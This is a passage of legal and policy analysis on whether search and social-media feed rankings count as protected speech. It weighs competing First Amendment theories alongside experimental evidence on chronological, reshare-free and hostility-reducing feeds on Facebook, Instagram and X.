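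Volokh and Falk would resist even the narrow duty. They point to a writer who lost a suit over a book's omission from the *New York Times* bestseller list, even though the newspaper presented the list as an objective compilation of sales. A technology adviser that had advertised its objectivity also defeated a claim over its rankings. These cases make it risky to treat a search engine's general reputation for neutrality as a promise. Secret payments are easier to regulate because the state can require a label on paid items, and the Federal Trade Commission warned search engines about undisclosed paid listings long ago.

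Other scholars doubted that advice is a separate category. Tushnet's (2013) notes on a discussion among law professors, *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3*, record the objection that the theory differs little from treating search engines as conduits. It is also unclear why users' trust would make Google a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first, but not the review site Yelp.

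### What listeners stand to lose

Grimmelmann asks what the ranker owes the user, while other writers begin with the user's own First Amendment right to receive information. The best precedent for this approach is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law made the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressees' First Amendment rights, so the ruling didn't depend on whether the foreign publishers had rights of their own.

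On this view, a law on feeds can need justification even if a feed is no one's speech. The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) takes its title from a joke among TikTok users that they built their own feeds with every click and pause. The joke supports the argument that a personalized feed reflects the user and not the company. It also gives the user a claim the company may lack, because a law against such feeds takes away a selection she helped make. Her ability to search for the same videos may not defeat that claim, since the addressees in *Lamont* won even though they could still get their mail by returning a card. But the law in *Lamont* singled out communist material, while California's applies whatever the videos are about.

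Free speech theory can also favour regulation. In *First Amendment Governance*, Dawood (2025) points out that scholars focus less on listeners than on speakers, and that private companies that control the means of communication can threaten free speech just as the state can. Balkin (2023) argues that when the interests of platforms and their users conflict, First Amendment rights mostly benefit the platforms. Mei (2026) traces this to a change in the Supreme Court's priorities since the 1970s, from the free circulation of information to the autonomy of editors.

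Listeners, however, disagree about whether they want a personalized feed. Texas could also describe H.B. 20 as a law for listeners, because it aimed to show them a wider range of opinion, but five justices rejected that aim. A judge therefore needs a way to distinguish laws that give users a choice from laws that choose for them. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act plainly gives users a choice.

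### Carriers that would have to choose

Supreme Court Justices Thomas and Alito have given some support to the idea that platforms are common carriers, which must serve everyone alike. Wilner defends it by arguing that American law has often limited the First Amendment rights of large, powerful companies when this preserved or expanded speech for the public.

Volokh took the idea seriously in a 2021 article, but he did not extend it to ranking. When a platform recommends new material, he wrote, the recommendation is its own speech, and "the government may not tell the platforms how to compose it". He quotes this passage in a post on *Moody*, *S. Ct. Recognizes Platforms' Right to Choose What Appears in "Curated Feeds"*. He treats hosting as a separate matter, so a rule that stopped YouTube from deleting a channel would raise a different question from a rule that made YouTube recommend it.

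Ohio sued to have Google Search declared a common carrier. The court refused because Google does not hold itself out as serving the public indifferently, according to a commentary published by PYMNTS, and so it did not reach the First Amendment. The commentary argues that the common carrier and First Amendment questions largely overlap, since a service that selects and arranges results is not carrying them indifferently. A telephone company can connect every caller, but only one website can come first on a search page, and a duty to treat all websites alike cannot determine which one.

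### Three services, five answers

The table shows how each view applies to the three services, assuming a law that restricts how the company ranks content and is not intended to censor.

| View | Search page | Feed driven only by past behaviour | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | The company's speech | Speech, if choosing what to predict and reward counts as editing | Doubtful, since little judgment is involved |
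| Tool | Not speech | Not speech | Not speech |
| Advice | Protected if honest | Protected if it honestly serves the user's aims | Gives no advice, but must keep to the order it promises |
| Listeners | Suspect if the law hides results from users | Depends on how well users can find the posts another way | Suspect if the law takes the feed away from people who want it |
| Common carrier | Not a carrier, on the Ohio court's reasoning | Volokh would leave ranking free and consider duties to host | Closest to carriage |

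Most of the disagreement about search comes from the tool theory, and few people defend a company's speech rights in a chronological feed. The main disagreement is over feeds based on users' past behaviour, even among people who agree about search.

Grimmelmann's advisor theory does not fit that feed easily, because a person who opens an app has not asked a question. But the theory may still apply, because the companies told Judge Davila that each recommendation is a message about what will interest the user. If that message is advice, the user can ask whether it is true. A company might know from surveys that people regret watching certain videos, yet keep recommending them because they increase watch time. Under Grimmelmann's theory, the state could then act against the mismatch between what the company tells users and what it maximizes, while leaving the company free to maximize watch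 time openly.

Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, think the class of algorithms without any content standards is "probably close to nil". If they are right, the middle column matters mainly when courts judge the scoring stage separately, as Davila did.

### Does a ranking need a message?

Benjamin relies on the statement in *Hurley* that protection does not depend on a narrow, succinctly articulable message. A platform, like a parade organizer, therefore does not have to be able to sum up what it presents in a sentence. This is a sound objection to judges who look for a theme in the posts.

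Wu answers that Benjamin's version of the test still requires a speaker with something to communicate, and that looser versions would treat almost anything as speech. If Google communicates an idea of "quality" through its results, so do the designers of his coffee maker, whose manufacturer advertises "Precision, Perfection, Passion". Zhao similarly argues that if the message "this is relevant to you" is enough to make a feed speech, a chronological feed would also be speech whenever its owner claimed to be sending that message.

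Balkin replies that algorithms maximize engagement because people programmed them to do so. In a passage Zhao quotes, he says those programmers further human goals in producing an "expressive product". Benjamin cites *Turner*, in which cable operators picked channels partly by guessing what customers wanted, and the Supreme Court still treated their choices as speech.

Zhao has two replies to Benjamin. First, a person who picks a channel because it is popular will inevitably form some view of its subject and quality, which software that processes only user reactions cannot do. Second, popularity was a reason for the cable operators' choices, whereas TikTok's software is instructed to select by popularity alone.

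These replies distinguish cable television but not every ranking by popularity. A bestseller list is compiled from sales, without any judgment of the books, and courts protect it. Google's early measure of a site counted other people's links to that site, and the *Search King* judge called the result an opinion. Neither ranking would meet Zhao's requirement that a recommender use features of the items themselves.

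A bestseller list is speech because its publisher is telling readers which books sold best. A warehouse manager might use the same list to decide which boxes to keep by the door, but nobody would call that arrangement speech. A feed combines a statement with an arrangement. By labeling it "For You", the company tells the user that it expects her to like what follows, and it then uses a formula she can't see to keep her watching. The company has a fair claim to First Amendment protection for the statement, but its claim for the formula is weaker because one of Benjamin's own reservations applies to choices such as a hidden weight on comments. He suggested that courts worried about the breadth of free speech law might exclude "editorial decisions that are neither obvious nor communicated to the reader".

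That reservation would not help a state that ordered a platform to favour certain subjects. Users can see which subjects fill their feeds, and the mandate would change what the platform presents to them as worth their attention.

### When the software learns

Volokh, Falk and Benjamin wrote about programs whose rules engineers could largely state. In the *Stanford Law Review*, Austin and Levy (2025) argue that the output of a machine-learning algorithm is not its programmers' speech. All earlier speech, they say, had "speech certainty", meaning that the speaker knew what he was saying, but programmers can never be certain what a learning algorithm will produce. In the two-post example, the engineer who sets the weight on comments does not know whether A or B will come first until the models have made their predictions.

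Austin and Levy's principle is too broad. Engineers also cannot be certain which posts a learned filter will remove as hate speech, yet the *Moody* majority relied on Facebook's millions of removals when it treated the News Feed as expression. Austin and Levy would need to explain why a filter's mistake, or merely an unexpected result, prevents the company from claiming the policy behind the filter as its own.

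A reviewer of Benjamin's article, writing in the online journal Jotwell, raised an earlier version of this worry that is easier to apply. The reviewer thought his test would run into trouble when an algorithm no longer follows its programmers' general intent. A hate-speech filter that makes errors still follows that intent. So does an engagement formula that fills a teenager's feed with diet videos nobody at the company had in mind, because the programmers asked for engagement. The question is then, again, whether the goal of engagement is a message.

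Language models complicate the question further because they can read the posts they rank. X's move to a system based on its own model, Grok, is a prominent example. Suppose a company instructs a model, in ordinary words, to put well-argued posts first and insults last. That instruction is a standard about content, written by people, and looks much more like editing than a weight on comments does. But the company still relies on the model to determine which posts are well argued, which is the delegation that troubled Justice Barrett.

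Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, thinks that the human choices around a model are enough for First Amendment protection. Companies select its training data, set its training objectives and build the guardrails that limit its answers, and he regards all three as editorial control under *Moody*. He relies equally on the public's right to encounter ideas whatever their source. This second argument does not depend on anyone's intent, so it is safer if models become harder to predict. Grimmelmann, in *Speech In, Speech Out*, discusses a similar proposal by Ronald Collins and David Skover, who would protect robotic speech because the receiver finds it meaningful. He agrees with their answer but considers it incomplete.

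Benjamin told Duke Law Magazine in 2023 that large language models raise the same questions as Google's ranking algorithms, since they "are still programs that are created by humans". He also said the models were not reasoning on their own, an assumption that has become much harder to defend. Peters doubts the editing analogy for a different reason, arguing in *Machine Manipulation* that an AI editor does not serve the values for which the First Amendment protects editors.

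Generative ranking weakens the tool view most clearly. Wu conceded that material a search company produces and endorses itself will sometimes be protected speech, and a written answer at the top of a results page is much closer to that than an index is. Generative ranking also weakens the carrier view, because a service that reads every post to judge its merit is not serving everyone alike. It strengthens the advisor view, because a user can tell a model in her own words what she wants, and a court can compare her request with what she got.

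### Does the label matter?

Several American scholars now think the search for the right comparison is the problem. In a 2018 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Heather Whitney argued that courts should decide what the First Amendment covers by looking to its purpose, not to "a collection of ill-suited analogies". The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) summarizes an article by Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein, who believe that the doctrine of editorial discretion distorts the debate and propose a different framework. Volokh has been more accepting: in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power* (2025), he agrees with much of Douek and Lakier's criticism of the Supreme Court's recent cases but focuses on what those cases mean for the future. Lower courts also have to work from those cases, so Whitney's advice is most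 useful to the Supreme Court.

Outside the United States, the choice of analogy seldom decides a case. *Social Media Platform Regulation in the US and the EU* (Tourkochoriti, 2026) compares how the two systems treat hate speech and misinformation, and examines the European rights doctrines that allow platform regulation. Under those doctrines, a platform can be a speaker and still lose its case, as Amazon did before the General Court. Dawood, at the University of Toronto, asks what a well-functioning speech environment requires. A judge could consider that question without first deciding whether a feed resembles a newspaper.

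The American theories can still help courts in Europe and Canada decide whether a restriction on expression is justified. A platform that has refused a news channel after considering its broadcasts loses more from an order to carry it than a platform whose formula merely ranked it low. Google could complain to the European Court of Human Rights that Russia had forced it to restore a channel. Its complaint would have been weaker if Russia had only told it to stop counting comments when ranking content.

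## Can a rule that ignores content leave speech alone?

An order to stop counting comments when ranking posts mentions no subject or speaker, but it would still change what people read, because some kinds of posts draw more comments than others. Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Google until 2015, examined this problem in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021). By amplification she means features such as ranked feeds and recommended videos, which show a post to more people than hosting alone would. She describes herself as largely sceptical of laws that regulate amplification.

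### Speech and reach

Supporters of such laws often say that free speech is not the same as free reach. Keller accepts this distinction for companies, which may host a post without recommending it, but not for legislatures. In *Playboy*, the cable case that the companies cited against California, the Supreme Court said that a content-based burden on speech faces the same scrutiny as a ban. A law requiring platforms to demote medical misinformation would therefore be as hard to defend as one requiring them to delete it. Companies that risk liability for what they recommend will also demote lawful posts to be safe, and the people who wrote those posts may never notice.

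Keller therefore looks for content-neutral limits, which do not favor one message over another. One is a "circuit breaker" that stops any post from spreading past a set number of views. But breaking news spreads suddenly, so the limit would most affect posts like the video of George Floyd's death. A limit on how fast an account may gain followers would protect people who already have an audience.

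Chronological order has similar problems. It rewards whoever posts most often and prevents a platform from demoting posts that almost break its rules. It is also hard to define. If fifty people whom a user follows repost the same item, the feed must either show it fifty times or depart from strict order. Keller also doubts that a chronological mandate is neutral towards the platform, since it prevents the platform from conveying the message "I predict you'll like this".

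She is more hopeful about privacy and competition laws that let users choose how a feed works. If a user turns off profiling and stops seeing an author's posts, the author has lost a reader through that reader's choice and has little reason to blame the state.

The usual reply is that every rule about the means of communication has side effects. Keller gives some examples herself. Closing an unhygienic tavern also closes a place where people talk. In 1949 the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance against sound trucks, although a dissent objected that it favoured people backed by newspapers. Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, whom Keller cites for the contrary view, think that regulating recommendations can "largely sidestep these freedom of expression problems" by focusing on how companies use technical systems for business ends. American courts also generally look to a rule's purpose, and can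 treat the rule as content-neutral even if it burdens some messages more than others.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "neutral". A legislator who calls a rule neutral may mean that it does not target content, so an engineer could apply it without knowing what any post says. She may mean that it does not affect content, so people would still see the same mix of politics, news and jokes. Or she may mean that it does not favour a viewpoint, even if it changes the mix. Reading the statute is usually enough to tell whether it targets content, but its effects on the mix and on the balance of opinion have to be measured, as several experiments have done.

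### Newest first on Facebook and Instagram

In the largest early test, run around the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed and left others with the default ranking. Guess and colleagues reported the experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October to December, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

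People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that people with the default feed spent 73 percent more time a day on the platforms than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. Some of them turned to other platforms, spending about two extra hours on TikTok and five and a half on YouTube over the whole study, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

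On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more political posts and over two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources, but 43 percent fewer uncivil posts. On Instagram, the increases were smaller and uncivil posts did not decrease. The researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Three months may have been too short to change them, and the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could have influenced what those friends shared.

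The same project tested a stricter version of Keller's circuit breaker by removing all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. This cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by about 31 percent. Participants knew less about the news as a result, because reshares carry more reliable reporting than unreliable material. Their polarization did not change significantly. A numerical limit would have a smaller effect than removing all reshares, but the result supports Keller's prediction that limits on virality restrict news.

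### X with its algorithm on and off

In 2023, X offered users both an algorithmic and a chronological feed, which let researchers test them without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it. The main sample was 4,965 people. For some of them, a browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed.

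The table compares the two experiments. The chronological figures for Facebook are calculated from the reported percentage changes. Each platform's researchers classified posts in their own way, so the useful comparison is across each row.

| Share of posts | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, political | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
| Facebook, untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
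| Facebook, uncivil | 3.2% | about 1.8% |
| X, political | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| X, conservative | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| X, liberal | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| X, news outlets | 11.3% | 26.7% |
| X, political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| X, entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% |

Putting the newest posts first raised the share of political posts on Facebook and lowered it on X. The same rule can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how the platform ranked posts before.

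The effect on opinions depended on which feed users started with. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They were also less likely to cut back their use of X. Users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in their views, and their engagement fell only slightly. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility between the parties.

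The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ from others in ways that a survey doesn't measure.

On the evidence from X, a chronological mandate in 2023 would have taken more audience from conservatives than from liberals. A conservative activist could call that bias, and a liberal could answer that the mandate only removed an advantage X had been giving conservatives. Whether the mandate is biased depends on which feed one treats as the starting point, so Keller's doubts about defining an unamplified service apply here too. The mandate's terms favour neither side, but it would still affect the balance of opinion.

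### Moving hostile posts down

Other researchers have changed feeds based on the content of posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X that 1,256 people completed during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A political post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts lower in some participants' feeds and inserted more of them into others'. It did not delete any posts (Stanford University, *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature*, 2025).

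People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers first reported no significant effect on time spent, but in the version published in *Science* in 2025 they reported that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

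An American law requiring this re-ranking would target content. It would arguably also target viewpoints, since opposition to bipartisanship is an opinion, even if people in both parties hold it. Yet the re-ranking had about the same measured effect on readers in both parties, while switching on X's own algorithm mainly moved Republicans and independents, and in one direction. So whether a rule targets opinions does not determine whether it shifts the balance between the parties.

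*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these tests, which followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The test again used a browser extension, this time to compare the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. One alternative raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lowered posts that contained insults or moral outrage. Another added articles from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, which made up at most 15 percent of the feed.

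Across all five, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, and those who received extra news did not know significantly more about current events. These effects are small and were measured only on desktop computers. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then have reason to post differently, but nobody has tested that.

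*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that the Meta experiments found no reduction in polarization because they tested different algorithms. That is plausible, since chronological order and the removal of reshares changed the feed a great deal without reducing hostility, while the rankings that did reduce hostility selected posts for their tone or source. But selecting by content does not guarantee an effect. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in knowledge, polarization or turnout.

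### Three rules that name no topic

A legislature could make a non-profiled feed the default. If platforms complied by showing posts from followed accounts in chronological order, the table suggests that news outlets would gain a great deal of space on X, while entertainers and activists would lose some. On Facebook, it suggests that unreliable sources would gain space. Ranking by general popularity instead would produce a different mix, which these experiments did not test.

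People may leave a default, whereas the participants on X were paid to stay. But 76 percent of those participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, so the legal default would probably decide what most people see. That weakens Keller's point about choice. If an author's readers never open their settings, the author loses them because of the default the state chose. The effect may be greatest for new users, such as teenagers opening their first account, if early exposure to an algorithm has a lasting influence on whom people follow.

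A cap on time also changes what people see. Someone who must stop after an hour sees only the top of the feed, so the platform's ranking matters more. The cap also puts long items at a disadvantage, since a forty-minute lecture uses up time that could hold dozens of clips. Among Piccardi's participants, the median time with X open in front of them was 19 minutes a day and the average was 44, so a one-hour cap would leave most of them unaffected and restrict the heaviest users, who might then move to another app with a different mix of content, as some people did in 2020.

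The experiments closest to a cap cut people off completely, so they test only the extreme case. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, from 2020, leaving reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance.

A ban on engagement signals, such as predicted likes and comments, would change more of the ranking formula. In the earlier example, the order of two posts depended on the weight given to comments. If political quarrels draw the most comments, removing that weight would push political posts down even though the rule wouldn't mention politics. Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so a ban would probably reduce the audience for posts that are already popular.

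It is harder to say whether a ban on engagement-based ranking would also make feeds less hostile. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Compared with tweets from a chronological timeline, those chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left users thinking better of their own political side and worse of the other. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts as a whole drew more than other posts. A ban might therefore reduce the amount of politics in feeds without making the remaining political posts more civil. Much would depend on what the platform used to rank posts instead, such as users' explicit requests or the time of posting.

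### Choosing a purpose

A state could truthfully defend any of these rules as not targeting content, but not by claiming that people would keep seeing the same speech. It would need evidence from the particular platform before claiming that no side would gain.

The state's purpose also matters because, under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the rule serves its aim. If the aim is to protect sleep or personal data, the rule can succeed whatever people read. If the aim is to reduce political hostility or misinformation, the rule succeeds only by changing what they read, so evidence that it works is also evidence that it affects content. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the rule, but challengers can argue that its neutral wording is a pretext. Keller expects users to make that argument because lawmakers often name the posts they dislike. A legislator who urged a chronological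 feed on X to reduce the reach of conservative activists would be relying on much the same interest that Texas asserted in *Moody*, with the political sides reversed.

In Canada, a law can limit expression through its effect alone. A news outlet that lost most of its Facebook audience to a ban on reshares could use the 2020 figures to show such a limit. The government would then have to justify the limit, and the law's neutral purpose would help the government do so.
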